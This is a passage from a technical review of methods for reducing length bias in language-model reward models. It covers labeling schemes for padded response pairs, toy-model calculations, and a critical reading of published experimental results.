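| It reduces stress | It lowers cortisol levels associated with stress | Changed |
| No such claim | Aerobic exercise such as jogging or cycling is especially good | New |
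| No such claim | The benefits come with at least 30 minutes a day | New |

None of the three claims survived unchanged, and two new ones appeared. The method can also err because a language model may miss a claim or split one into two. Borisov and colleagues make a similar complaint about ConCISE, a 2025 measure that has language models compress an answer and check that its meaning is preserved. The results depend on the model and its instructions.

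People should therefore audit a random sample. They should see the two versions in random order, without knowing which one is the edit, and say whether either contains anything a reader could use that the other lacks. Asking which response they prefer would not work. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 lengthened responses against a shortened version, and reported 71.9% agreement on the 89 pairs without a tied or fully split vote. Their formula counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so the judges were unanimous on only about 16% of those pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen by coin toss.

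The sample does not need to be large. If auditors find no faults in 300 pairs, the true fault rate is very likely below 1%. If they find 30, the rate is about 10%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. At 10%, a set of 474,000 edits would contain about 47,000 faulty ones.

### When extra text counts as content

Some added text is hard to classify even for a careful auditor, and caveats are the most important case. In the egg answer, "Results may vary" is padding, but "Boil it for longer if you live high in the mountains" is content, because water boils at a lower temperature there and a reader who follows the plain answer gets a runny egg. This advice is useless to someone at sea level, but the editor doesn't know where the reader lives. A workable rule is to count a caveat as content if it could change what a reader does or how far the reader should trust the answer.

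By that rule, expressions of doubt are content, and Fein and colleagues show why they are hard to label. Writing r for the score, they argue that a good reward model should satisfy

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, so the right label for a pair that differs only in a hedge depends on whether the answer is correct. In tests of five reward models, all five preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried a hedge. Treating hedges as padding would strengthen this preference for unhedged answers and could make trained policies hedge less. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more uncertain when their answers were wordy, so a policy's hedges may be informative. It is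 safest to leave expressions of doubt out of the padding.

Repetition can also be useful. Suppose a pupil asks how to divide by a fraction, and the answer gives the rule (flip the fraction and multiply), works through an example, and then repeats the rule. The last sentence adds no claim, so a check based on a list of claims would count it as padding, but many teachers would keep it. Borisov and colleagues avoided such cases by choosing only prompts for which a short answer is clearly enough, and they revised or dropped any prompt whose minimal answer the reviewers kept disagreeing about. A developer could likewise repeat sentences only in answers to factual questions and simple requests. But the reward model's training pairs would then contain no repetition in long, open-ended answers, where policies have the most room to repeat themselves. Adding plain filler to those answers can partly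 make up for this.

The last hard case is a "redundant" sentence that introduces something new. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the original response mentions that a musician's albums are among the best-selling solo albums ever released. The edit repeats this and adds that it shows his "enduring popularity and influence". Popularity more or less follows from the sales, but influence doesn't. The addition wouldn't mislead a reader, and an auditor might well let it pass. Still, it is easy to be strict, because edits are easy to generate. Kim and colleagues generated 474,000 length edits from 50,000 pairs, so they could have thrown away half of them and still had four or five per pair on average.

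## How to label the padded pairs and train on them

Once a padded response has passed the content checks, its label determines what the reward model learns from it. The table shows five labeling schemes.

| Scheme | What the label marks as better | What it marks as worse |
|---|---|---|
| Strict label | The original response | Its padded copy |
| Tie label | Neither | Neither |
| Padded loser | The winner of a natural preference pair | A padded version of the loser |
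| Reversed ranking | The response that lost before the lengths were equal | The response that won before |
| Length in the prompt | A response under a prompt that suits its length | The same response under a prompt that suits it less |

Only the strict label and the tie label compare a response with its own padded copy.

### Strict labels and ties

Write Δ for the padded copy's score minus the original's, and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) for the Bradley-Terry probability that goes with a gap of Δ. The two losses are

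strict loss = −log σ(−Δ)

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The tie loss counts the pair as half a win for each response. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses it on several kinds of pair, including paraphrases, and gives it the same weight as the ordinary preference loss. The paper's printed formula has an extra minus sign in front of the tie term, which would favor large gaps between the two scores. Since the paper's stated aim is a gap near zero, the sign is almost certainly a mistake and should be removed when copying the formula.

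The slope of each loss determines how hard training pushes the padded copy's score down relative to the original's. It is σ(Δ) for the strict loss and σ(Δ) − ½ for the tie loss.

| Padded copy's lead, Δ | Push under a strict label | Push under a tie label |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −0.23 |

A tie label moves the two scores closer together and has no effect once they are equal. If the padded copy scores lower than the original, the tie label raises its score, so ties can also correct a reward model that penalizes length too much. A strict label keeps lowering the padded copy's score relative to the original, though ever more weakly, however large the gap becomes. The minimum of the tie loss is log 2, or about 0.69, so a plateau at that value means that the reward model has learned the ties.

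If padding wastes the reader's time, the original is better and labeling the pair a tie is slightly false. But judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred the lengthened response in 33.7% of pairs, a rough figure because some edits were faulty and some votes were split. Always labeling the padded copy as worse is therefore stricter than those judges were.

A developer can also choose a label between the two. If q is the probability that a reader prefers the padded copy, the loss becomes

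−[q log σ(Δ) + (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)]

and it is lowest at Δ = log(q/(1 − q)). Setting q to ½ gives the tie loss and setting it to 0 gives the strict loss. With q = 0.337, training would aim to put the padded copy 0.68 behind the original and would stop there.

The choice of label also affects the policy. If padded pairs are labeled as ties, the policy gains nothing by adding or cutting padding, so the reward would not counteract other causes of length growth, such as GRPO's own tendency to lengthen outputs. Strict labels would reward the policy for cutting padding.

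### A toy model with length as its only input

How much the labels change a reward model depends on how many padded pairs it trains on. Suppose a toy reward model scores responses only by length, giving w points for every 100 tokens. In every natural pair, one response is 150 tokens longer than the other, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate, 59.78%, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, using evaluation pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations.

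The longer response always scores 1.5w higher, so the toy model gives it the same probability of winning in every pair, σ(1.5w). The loss is lowest when this probability equals the share of pairs that the longer response wins, which is 0.6. So 1.5w = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and w = 0.27.

If 1,000 strictly labeled padded pairs are added to 1,000 natural pairs, all with a gap of 150 tokens, the longer response wins 600 of the 2,000 pairs. If the padded pairs are labeled as ties instead, and each tie counts as half a win, it wins 1,100. With only 200 strictly labeled padded pairs, it wins 600 of 1,200.

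| Training data | Share won by the longer response | 1.5w | w, per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 natural pairs | 60% | 0.405 | 0.27 |
| plus 1,000 strict labels | 30% | −0.847 | −0.56 |
| plus 1,000 ties | 55% | 0.201 | 0.13 |
| plus 200 strict labels | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Adding one strict label for every five natural pairs removes the length bias exactly, but adding more reverses it. At w = −0.56, a policy would gain more than half a point for every 100 tokens it removed, whether or not they were useful. Ties can't reverse the bias, because the longer response's share of wins never falls below 50%. Even 10,000 ties would leave w at 0.02.

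Ties look weak here only because the toy model has no other way to fit the natural labels. Suppose the longer response in each natural pair also makes one more useful point, and the model has a second weight, c, for points. The natural pairs now fix only the sum 1.5w + c, which has to be 0.405. Setting w = 0.27 and c = 0 fits them as well as setting w = 0 and c = 0.405, which is the same ambiguity as between reward models A and B. The ties resolve the ambiguity because they require w = 0. The model can then fit both the natural pairs and the ties, so w goes all the way to zero instead of halfway, and adding more ties only gets it there faster.

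With strict labels, w has no such resting point. With w = −1 and c = 1.905, the sum is still 0.405 and the natural pairs fit as well as before, but the padded pairs fit better than at w = 0. With w = −2 they fit better still. The balance at one-fifth is gone, and even a few strict labels will keep pushing w down as long as training continues. Real data contains pairs that push w back up, such as long answers that win without making more points, and real training stops after a few passes. But the size of the length penalty would then depend on when training stopped, which isn't a good way to set it.

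Bharadwaj and colleagues saw a similar overshoot with list formatting. They had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses in a more structured format and always labelled the original chosen response as preferred, so their pairs did not compare a response with a copy of itself. Before this training, their reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, and afterwards they favoured them less.

A margin loss limits the damage. Kim and colleagues trained with

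loss = max(0, 0.5 − score of preferred response + score of other response)

which is zero once the preferred response leads by 0.5. On a 150-token gap, a strict label would stop pushing at w = −0.33.

### Padding the loser of a natural pair

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected response in a natural pair and kept the chosen response as the winner, so the label carries over from the original pair. They did not pair a response with its own padded copy.

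Pairing the chosen response with a padded version of the rejected one makes the label less sensitive to mistakes in the edit. If GPT-4o adds a small useful fact to the rejected response, the chosen one is probably still better, so the label is still right. If the pair were a response and its own padded copy, with the original labeled strictly better, the same fact could make the label wrong.

The drawback is that the pair differs in content as well as length. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0, the rejected one scores 1.0, and padding adds 0.5. The padded rejected response scores 1.5 and still loses, so a reward model that rewards padding already ranks the pair correctly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.38, compared with 0.62 if the padded response were paired with its own original. Part of that gradient will also go toward raising the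 chosen response's score for its content, which doesn't reduce the bonus for padding. The scheme works best on close pairs, where padding is enough to put the rejected response ahead.

The choice of which responses to pad also matters. If only losers contain padding, padding predicts losing in every added pair, and a length-only model would overshoot as it does with strict labels. Including a few padded winners, paired with clearly worse losers, would weaken that signal.

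Bharadwaj and colleagues' selection rule is hard to apply to length. They used only natural pairs in which neither response already had the bias, and for length they counted the longer response in a pair as having it. Taken literally, this rule leaves only pairs of equal length.

### Reversing a ranking that flips

Kim and colleagues built their training pairs from the flips they had counted for the flip ratio. Suppose A is long, B is short, and the reference reward model scores A higher. An editor shortens A to B's length, giving A′. If the reference model now scores B above A′, they conclude that A won because of its length, and they train on the pair (A′, B) with B as the winner.

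Shortening may instead have removed the content that earned A its win. Suppose someone asks how to fix a dripping tap. A takes 300 tokens and gives five steps, including turning off the water, while B takes 80 tokens and gives three. An editor who has to cut A to 80 tokens may drop the step about the water. B then deserves to beat A′, and the label on that pair is correct. But it doesn't follow that B is better than A, even though Kim and colleagues write the ranking as A′ = A < B. Their training data doesn't enforce A′ = A either, because no pair compares a response with its own shortened or lengthened version.

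Lengthening a response is riskier than shortening one. If the editor stretches B to 300 tokens, giving B′, and the reference model scores B′ above A, the label flips. The new label trains the reward model to prefer three steps with filler to five steps without it. GPT-4o-mini's smoother prose could easily cause such a flip. The method's worked example covers only shortening, but the data must also include lengthened responses, because the 23,651 flagged pairs yielded 198,778 relabelled ones. That is about 8.4 per flagged pair, more than the roughly five edits on each side of a pair.

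The new label is also less of a correction than it seems, because it repeats the reference model's own ranking. A pair is flipped only when that model already scored the new winner higher, and no person checks the result. If the reference model was the reward model that Kim and colleagues later fine-tuned, its rankings matched the new labels before training began, and only the 0.5 margin gave it anything to learn. The paper's wording also leaves open that it was the base model with an untrained scoring layer, in which case the labels are arbitrary.

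Finally, the two responses in each relabelled pair have about the same length. The length-only toy model would give them equal scores for any w, so it would learn nothing about length from them. A real reward model could learn to give content more weight, so that length decides fewer rankings, but it might still reward padding just as much. Correcting that directly requires pairs that differ in length but not in content.

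A more careful version would have people, or a strong judge other than the reference model, compare A′ with B afresh. It would also keep the pairs whose ranking did not change. Kim and colleagues dropped these pairs, including all 26,210 below their flip threshold, although a longer response's win after shortening is good evidence that its content was better.

### Companion pairs with equal length and worse content

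A reward model fine-tuned only on padded pairs may learn to ignore, or penalize, any added text. Kim and colleagues therefore also included pairs of responses with about the same length but different content. For a response A, GPT-4o-mini wrote the other version, A″, and the label marks A as better. Since the lengths are about equal, the reward model can fit the label only by finding some other difference, ideally the quality of the content. In the two-weight toy model, these pairs increase c and provide no information about w.

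GPT-4o-mini made 213,699 companion pairs, slightly more than the number of relabelled pairs. It removed details, elaborated, substituted facts, turned figurative language into literal statements or the reverse, and combined these methods.

Some of the results are not worse. In one example, the elaborated version of a response about a musician's albums names two of his hit songs and the albums they came from. A reader would probably consider that an improvement, but the label trains the reward model to score it lower. A substitution in the same response, which changes his "fourth" studio album to his "fifth", is clearly worse if the original was right. Another example changes "Studying improves cognitive skills" to "Reading books enhances memory and focus", which is a different claim but not obviously a worse one. The filter would not have caught these cases because it tested whether the meaning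 had changed, not whether the response had got worse.

Another, simpler flaw is that the original beats the rewritten text in every companion pair, so a reward model could do well on all 213,699 pairs by detecting GPT-4o-mini's style.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* largely avoids this. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to identify the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then changes one of them at a time. The original is labeled as the better answer when the rewrite degrades a good answer, and the rewrite is labeled as better when it improves a weak one, so the rewriter's style doesn't predict the label. Crome doesn't hold length fixed, though, and an improved answer will often be longer.

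To cancel that, Crome attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Two answers about vaccines, one longer and better than the other, are equally useless to someone who asked about tax returns, so their difference in length shouldn't affect the reward. This method needs no padding, so it can't damage the content. But the reward model might learn to ignore length only in irrelevant answers, and a policy's padded answers are usually relevant.

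A developer who wants companion pairs alongside padded ones can most safely degrade a response by replacing a true fact with a false one or removing a step that the reader needs. Both changes are easy to check. Having the editor also paraphrase the original would remove the difference in style.

### Putting the length in the prompt

All of these schemes treat extra length as worthless or harmful, but sometimes the user wants it. If a prompt asks for a 500-word essay, a strict label favoring a 150-word version with the same points would be wrong. The simplest precaution is to leave such prompts out of the padded pairs.

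Cai and colleagues instead add length requests to the prompts. Their method keeps the response fixed and compares two prompts. Take an ordinary preference pair with a prompt x, a chosen response of 200 words and a rejected response of 120 words. The method makes two new training examples:

| Response | Better prompt | Worse prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, 200 words | x | "Use 100 words or less" + x |
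| Rejected, 120 words | "Use 150 words or less" + x | x |

The chosen response breaks the added limit, so it should score lower under the prompt that contains the limit. The rejected response meets its limit, so it should score higher there. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with prompts in place of responses. Writing x₁ for the prompt with the broken limit, x₂ for the prompt with the limit that is met, and r for the score,

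loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected))

where λ sets the weight of the second kind of pair. The reward model trains on these examples together with the ordinary pairs. No language model has to rewrite anything, so the content can't change.

The more obvious approach is to keep the usual format and add a length limit that only one of the two responses meets. When Cai and colleagues tried this, accuracy on length instructions rose quickly, but accuracy on response quality rose at first and then fell. Length alone was enough to predict the label, so the reward models came to rely mostly on it.

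It is less clear how comparing prompts would reduce length bias. Cai and colleagues suggest that a reward model that learns to represent length explicitly will rely on it less when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular length. The toy model doesn't support this. Both sides of each new example contain the same response, so their lengths are equal and the natural pairs alone determine w.

Another of their findings suggests a different explanation. When they replaced each prompt with an empty one or a random one from the data, their ordinary reward models still picked the same response in over 85% of pairs, so those models were mostly ignoring the prompt. A model that ignores the prompt gives both sides of a response-conditioned example the same score, so it has to read the prompt to fit the label. Once it reads the prompt, it can judge a response by more than its length. This explanation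 is a guess. If it is right, other kinds of instruction would help in the same way.

Both halves of the method are necessary. With either half alone, accuracy on length instructions was below 50% in all eight runs. With only the chosen responses, the prompt that contains a limit always loses, and the reward models learned to lower the score whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the response met it.

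Even with both halves, a reward model could predict the label from the quality of the response, because only chosen responses break limits and only rejected responses meet them. Adding some chosen responses that meet their limits and some rejected responses that break them would remove this shortcut.

### How many pairs to add

The published mixes differ too much to give much guidance. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned existing reward models on 1,000 length pairs and no natural ones. Kim and colleagues used 412,286 edited pairs and list no natural pairs among them. Cai and colleagues roughly doubled their data by adding examples.

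The toy model does at least offer a ceiling for strict labels. If p is the share of natural pairs that the longer response wins, the length weight is zero when

strict labels per natural pair = (2p − 1) × (natural length gap / padding gap)

If the padded and natural pairs have equal length gaps, this comes to about 11 strict labels per 100 natural pairs for the WebGPT data, where p is 55.7%, and about 26 for RLCD, where p is 63.1%. If the padding adds 300 tokens and the natural gap is 150, these numbers halve. They are upper limits because a real reward model can also use the content, so fewer strict labels can push its length weight below zero.

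Ties have no such ceiling, but adding more still has drawbacks. When a faulty edit adds real content, the tie label trains the model to give that content no credit, and more ties mean more of these errors. Ties also take up training time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes a way to use fewer added pairs, by keeping only those on which a reward model trained on the natural data is unsure or wrong. For ties, that would mean keeping the pairs with the largest score gaps.

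A sensible plan is to start with about one tied pair for every four natural pairs, try a few higher and lower shares, and compare the resulting reward models on unseen padded responses, including at least one type of padding not used in training. The best share is the smallest one that brings the average change in score per 100 added tokens close to zero without lowering accuracy on natural pairs where the longer response is better. If the policy still writes too much, the developer can replace some of the ties with strict labels, or with labels that give the padded copy a one-in-three chance of winning.

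The natural pairs should stay in the same training run because they pull the length weight back up. If the developer fine-tunes on strict labels alone, only the learning rate and the number of passes limit how far that weight falls.

The input limit also needs checking. Kim and colleagues cut off inputs at 512 tokens, as do Bharadwaj and colleagues. If the original response already reaches that limit and the padding comes at the end, the reward model receives two identical texts and learns nothing from the pair.

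## What happened to reward models trained on edited pairs

A reward model may stop favouring long responses because it has learned to judge content, or because it has stopped using length as a cue without learning anything to replace it. Length-controlled accuracy can rise in either case, so researchers also need a measure of how well the model judges responses in general. Most have used the RewardBench benchmark.

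### RewardBench and its chance levels

Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a good response and a worse one. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the good response higher, so random scoring would be right 50% of the time. Kim and colleagues report results for four categories. Chat has fairly easy comparisons between chatbot answers, and Chat Hard has closer ones, including trick instructions where the two answers look much alike. Safety covers requests that a chatbot should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. Reasoning covers maths and code.

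Malik and colleagues followed in 2025 with RewardBench 2, which has one good response and three worse ones for most prompts. The reward model must score the good one highest, so random scores would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues used five of its categories and left out a sixth, in which several answers are right. The five are factuality (475 prompts), precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter (160), maths (183), safety (450) and focus, meaning whether the answer stays on topic (495).

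A score well below chance, such as 33% on two-way items, is also informative, because a reward model needs a consistent preference to pick the worse response two times in three. Length bias could be the cause. Refusals are often short, so a reward model that favors longer responses may score a long harmful answer above a refusal. If the same preference helps in another category, the average of the two can be close to 50%, as if the model had no preference.

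### Losing the length cue

Kim and colleagues trained three models on their 412,286 edited pairs, made up of the relabelled pairs and the companion pairs. For the first, they updated all the weights of the baseline, an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters and a length-controlled accuracy of 24.9%. For the second, they trained the baseline with LoRA, which changes only small matrices added to the original weights. The third started from the base language model, OpenLLaMA-3B.

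They also compared these with ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that gives a reward model separate outputs for quality and length. They rebuilt ODIN on the same 3B language model. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Test | Chance | Baseline | Retrained baseline | LoRA version | Edited pairs only | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled accuracy | 50% | 24.9% | 49.3% | 24.8% | 50.8% | 46.3% |
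| RewardBench: Chat | 50% | 71.8% | 49.1% | 73.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 50% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 49.6% | 49.3% | 48.7% |
| RewardBench: Safety | 50% | 33.4% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 50.4% | 51.4% |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 50% | 42.0% | 49.5% | 42.7% | 48.2% | 48.5% |
| RewardBench: average | 50% | 48.6% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 48.6% | 49.6% |

Retraining nearly doubled length-controlled accuracy and raised the RewardBench average by two points, but the retrained model scored close to chance on every row of the table. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance. However, the baseline's one clear strength, 71.8% on Chat, disappeared, and the gains on Safety and Reasoning only raised below-chance scores to about chance. The three training runs scored 45.3%, 52.5% and 49.4% on Chat, as would be expected from random guessing.

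Length-controlled accuracy alone can't settle the matter. Write p_short for it and p_long for the accuracy on pairs in which the longer response won. Suppose that a reward model's log-odds of being right are its skill plus its lean toward length when the longer response deserves to win, and its skill minus its lean when the shorter one does. Then

skill = ½ [log-odds(p_long) + log-odds(p_short)]

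length lean = ½ [log-odds(p_long) − log-odds(p_short)]

where log-odds(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Here are two invented reward models:

| p_short | p_long | Skill | Length lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | −0.04 | 0 |
| 49% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Both models have a length-controlled accuracy of 49%, but one has neither skill nor length bias, and the other has plenty of both. Kim and colleagues don't report p_long, but the RewardBench scores suggest that their retrained model is much closer to the one with no skill. In their plot of score against length, the baseline's scores rise with length and the retrained models' scores stay flat, but random scores would also be flat.

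RewardBench 2 complicates this picture a little.

| RewardBench 2 | Chance | Baseline | Retrained baseline | LoRA version | Edited pairs only | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 25% | 36.4% | 46.1% | 36.1% | 41.6% | 30.1% |
| Precise instructions | 25% | 27.5% | 19.7% | 24.4% | 25.7% | 26.3% |
| Maths | 25% | 35.0% | 24.4% | 33.6% | 31.1% | 23.0% |
| Safety | 25% | 24.0% | 28.1% | 26.7% | 27.0% | 15.4% |
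| Focus | 25% | 23.8% | 19.9% | 23.2% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Average | 25% | 29.3% | 27.6% | 28.8% | 27.8% | 21.9% |

Kim and colleagues report a baseline average of 25.0%, but the five category scores average 29.3%, the figure in the table. The other printed averages all match their category scores, so 25.0% is probably a mistake. With the corrected figure, retraining lowered the average by 1.7 points instead of raising it by 2.6.

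Factuality is the exception. The retrained model scored 46.1%, nearly ten points above the baseline, and the model trained only on edited pairs scored 41.6%. With 475 prompts, sampling error is about two points. Some of the companion pairs have a substituted fact in the losing response, so the reward models may have learned from them to notice false details. If so, this is the only sign that the models learned something about quality from the edited pairs. The maths score fell from 35.0% to 24.4%, which is about chance.

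The two responses in each edited pair are about equally long, so it isn't obvious why training on these pairs removed the preference for length. Training all the weights on so much new data may have overwritten what the baseline had learned, including this preference. The drop in Chat accuracy fits this explanation.

The LoRA results fit this explanation too. The LoRA version stayed within 1.5 points of the baseline in every RewardBench category, and its length-controlled accuracy didn't change. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limits of LoRA with a frozen scoring layer. But Bharadwaj and colleagues also used LoRA, with matrices of the same rank, and shifted their reward models' preferences with only 1,000 pairs. Unlike Kim and colleagues' pairs, theirs differed in length. Kim and colleagues' LoRA version may therefore have kept its length bias because nothing in its training data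 contradicted it.

ODIN also scored near 50% on RewardBench, so a 3B language model from 2023 may be too weak to show what either method can do. But policies trained on the retrained reward models won more comparisons than policies trained on the baseline, which would be surprising if the scores were pure noise.

### Scoring the longer version higher less often

Bharadwaj and colleagues started from four better reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection of 80,000 preference pairs. To reduce length bias, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 pairs that matched the original winner with a lengthened version of the loser.

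Their test used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, each with a lengthened and a shortened version of the same answer by GPT-4o. Skew is the share of questions where the reward model scored the longer version higher, and miscalibration is the share where it disagreed with the majority of three people. They ran the same experiment for four other biases. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

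| Bias | Change in skew | Interval | Change in miscalibration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| List structure | −10.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

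Before training on edited pairs, the reward models scored the longer version higher for 60.1% of questions on average. Training lowered that by 15.2 points to about 45%, still above the 33.7% rate at which people preferred the longer version. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, so this method preserved general accuracy.

The small change in miscalibration is harder to interpret. Suppose a reward model picked the longer version at a rate m, regardless of which questions it was, while people preferred it at a rate h. The share of disagreements would be

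m(1 − h) + (1 − m)h

With h = 33.7%, the expected disagreement rate falls from 53.3% at m = 60.1% to 48.3% at m = 44.9%. A model that ignored which answers people found too long would therefore improve by 5 points just by picking the longer version less often. The measured improvement was 3.4 points, with an interval that includes zero. The reward models did pick the longer version less often overall, but there is no sign that they learned which padding people dislike. The human labels are also noisy, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

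A bigger test would give a more precise estimate of the change in skew. When the skew is near 50%, an interval of about 5 points either way requires roughly 770 pairs if the before and after results are treated as separate samples.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on a combination of 500 length, 500 jargon and 500 vagueness pairs. Length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% and miscalibration fell by 3.6 points, almost the same as with 1,000 length pairs alone. The jargon pairs may have helped because GPT-4o's longer versions tend to use wordy technical language. Their exercise example replaces "improves cardiovascular health" with "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality". RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

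GPT-4o edited both the training and test pairs, following much the same instructions. A reward model can't pass this test just by recognising GPT-4o's rewriting, since GPT-4o rewrote both versions of each test answer. But the longer versions in both sets have the same kind of padding, so the results don't show how the reward models would score a policy's own padding.

### Judging content when length is balanced

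Cai and colleagues got the clearest improvement in judging content with the method that compares the same response under prompts with and without a length limit. They used OpenAssistant conversations to train reward models from six language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and compared them with ordinary reward models and ODIN.

The ordinary reward models were barely more accurate than always picking the longer response, which gives 59.8% on the original test set. The six models averaged 60.1% with the correct prompt, 61.6% with an empty prompt and 60.6% with a random prompt from the data. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 368 pairs, so the standard error for one model is about 2.5 points and the differences between these averages mean little.

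Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each test pair into two, keeping the meanings similar, to remove the advantage of length. The better response is shorter in one pair and longer in the other, so always picking the longer response scores 50% on this balanced test.

| Starting model | Ordinary, original test | Ordinary, balanced test | ODIN, balanced test | Length limits in prompts, balanced test |
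|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 63.9% | 59.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 57.1% | 54.3% | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 56.3% | 59.0% | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.9% | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |
| Average | 60.1% | 58.0% | 61.6% | 71.3% |

These models score 10.4 to 16.9 points higher than the ordinary reward models. Unlike the retrained 3B model, they are far above chance on a test where length can't help, so their scores must depend on something else.

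Some of the gain could be skill that the length lean had hidden. In the skill-and-lean model, an accuracy of 71.3% with no lean means a skill of 0.91. For the same skill to give only 58.0% on the balanced test, the lean would have to be about 2.3, and the ordinary reward models would be right on 96% of pairs with a longer winner and 20% of pairs with a shorter one. That is conceivable, since the 3B baseline got 24.9% on pairs with a much shorter winner. But a model like that would score about 65% on the original test, and the ordinary ones averaged 60.1%. So the new training probably also improved their judgement of content, perhaps by making them use the prompt, though more varied training data could also have helped.

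In a test close to the padded-copy test a developer would want, Cai and colleagues also rewrote each preferred response at three lengths with the same meaning and scored all three. The ordinary reward models' scores rose with length, ODIN's went up and down, and those of the models trained with length limits stayed almost level. They report this for two models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

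Both tests depend on GPT-4o having kept the meaning of the responses it rewrote. But the training responses were never edited, so the models can't have learned to recognise GPT-4o's padding.

### Added pairs that don't target length

A developer may be able to reduce length bias without editing pairs for length. When Singhal and colleagues tried a generic augmentation of the training data, the correlation between score and length on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to 0.35. Accuracy stayed about the same, whereas the 3B model's Chat accuracy collapsed after retraining. A correlation of 0.35 is still large enough for a policy to exploit.

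Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, used responses to other prompts. Their starting point is that length, bold type and stock phrases are visible in a response whatever the prompt was, while usefulness depends on the prompt. For each prompt, they take its own two responses and the responses from two other randomly chosen examples, six in all. These make 15 possible pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Label |
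|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own two responses | 1 | The original preference |
| One of its own responses and one from another prompt | 8 | Its own response wins |
| Two responses from other prompts | 6 | Tie |

The ties rest on the same reasoning as the ties on unrelated questions in Crome, described earlier. The pairs in the middle row assume that the original loser is at least an acceptable answer, since they prefer it over even a good answer to another question.

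The length-only toy model shows why this could work. The longer response wins 60% of the time in the original pairs. It should win about half the time in the other 14, since the shuffling gives every response the same chance of being the outsider. That averages to 50.7% over all 15 pairs, and if every gap is 150 tokens, the length weight drops from 0.27 to about 0.02 per 100 tokens. As with any ties, a model that also uses content could reach a length weight of zero.

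Liu and colleagues go further and argue that training on these pairs removes any causal link from such features to the preference label. Their proof relies on the labels of the added pairs, but the original pairs are still skewed. A reward model could therefore learn to ignore length only in off-topic responses, which is also a weakness of Crome's ties.

They tested the scheme with Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, and RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, which is about 18% fewer errors. RewardBench doesn't test for length bias, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from ignoring length and how much from reading prompts more carefully. Unlike the other reward models here, theirs reads two responses together and picks one instead of scoring each separately.

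*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports that Crome improved average RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4%. Crome's edits can change length as well as quality, so these gains, too, are evidence about general quality more than about length.

### Stronger reward models

Size is not the main difference between the reward models in these experiments and current open ones. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the 2025 model used in the GRPO runs described earlier, has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the largest models in Cai and colleagues' study and the one in Liu and colleagues' study. Bharadwaj and colleagues used models with up to 27 billion parameters, but their published changes are averages over four models, so the effect on the largest one isn't clear.

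The bigger difference is how good the reward models were to begin with. Cai and colleagues' ordinary reward models barely beat the rule of picking the longer response, so they had a lot of length bias to remove and little skill to damage. The 2025 Skywork model's scores correlated only weakly with length within a prompt. Such a model is unlikely to gain 13 points as theirs did, and careless training could do it more damage.

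Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment is the closest match because it fine-tuned reward models that were already strong. Training on 1,000 edited pairs can make such models favour longer versions less often, with almost no loss in RewardBench performance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers always labelled the lengthened response as worse, which could be the wrong correction for some newer reward models that already score wordy but correct maths answers too low. Labelling the pairs as ties would be safer for those models.

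None of these experiments trained a reward model on responses paired with their own padded copies, which is the simplest form of the remedy.

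## Matching responses by length instead of padding them

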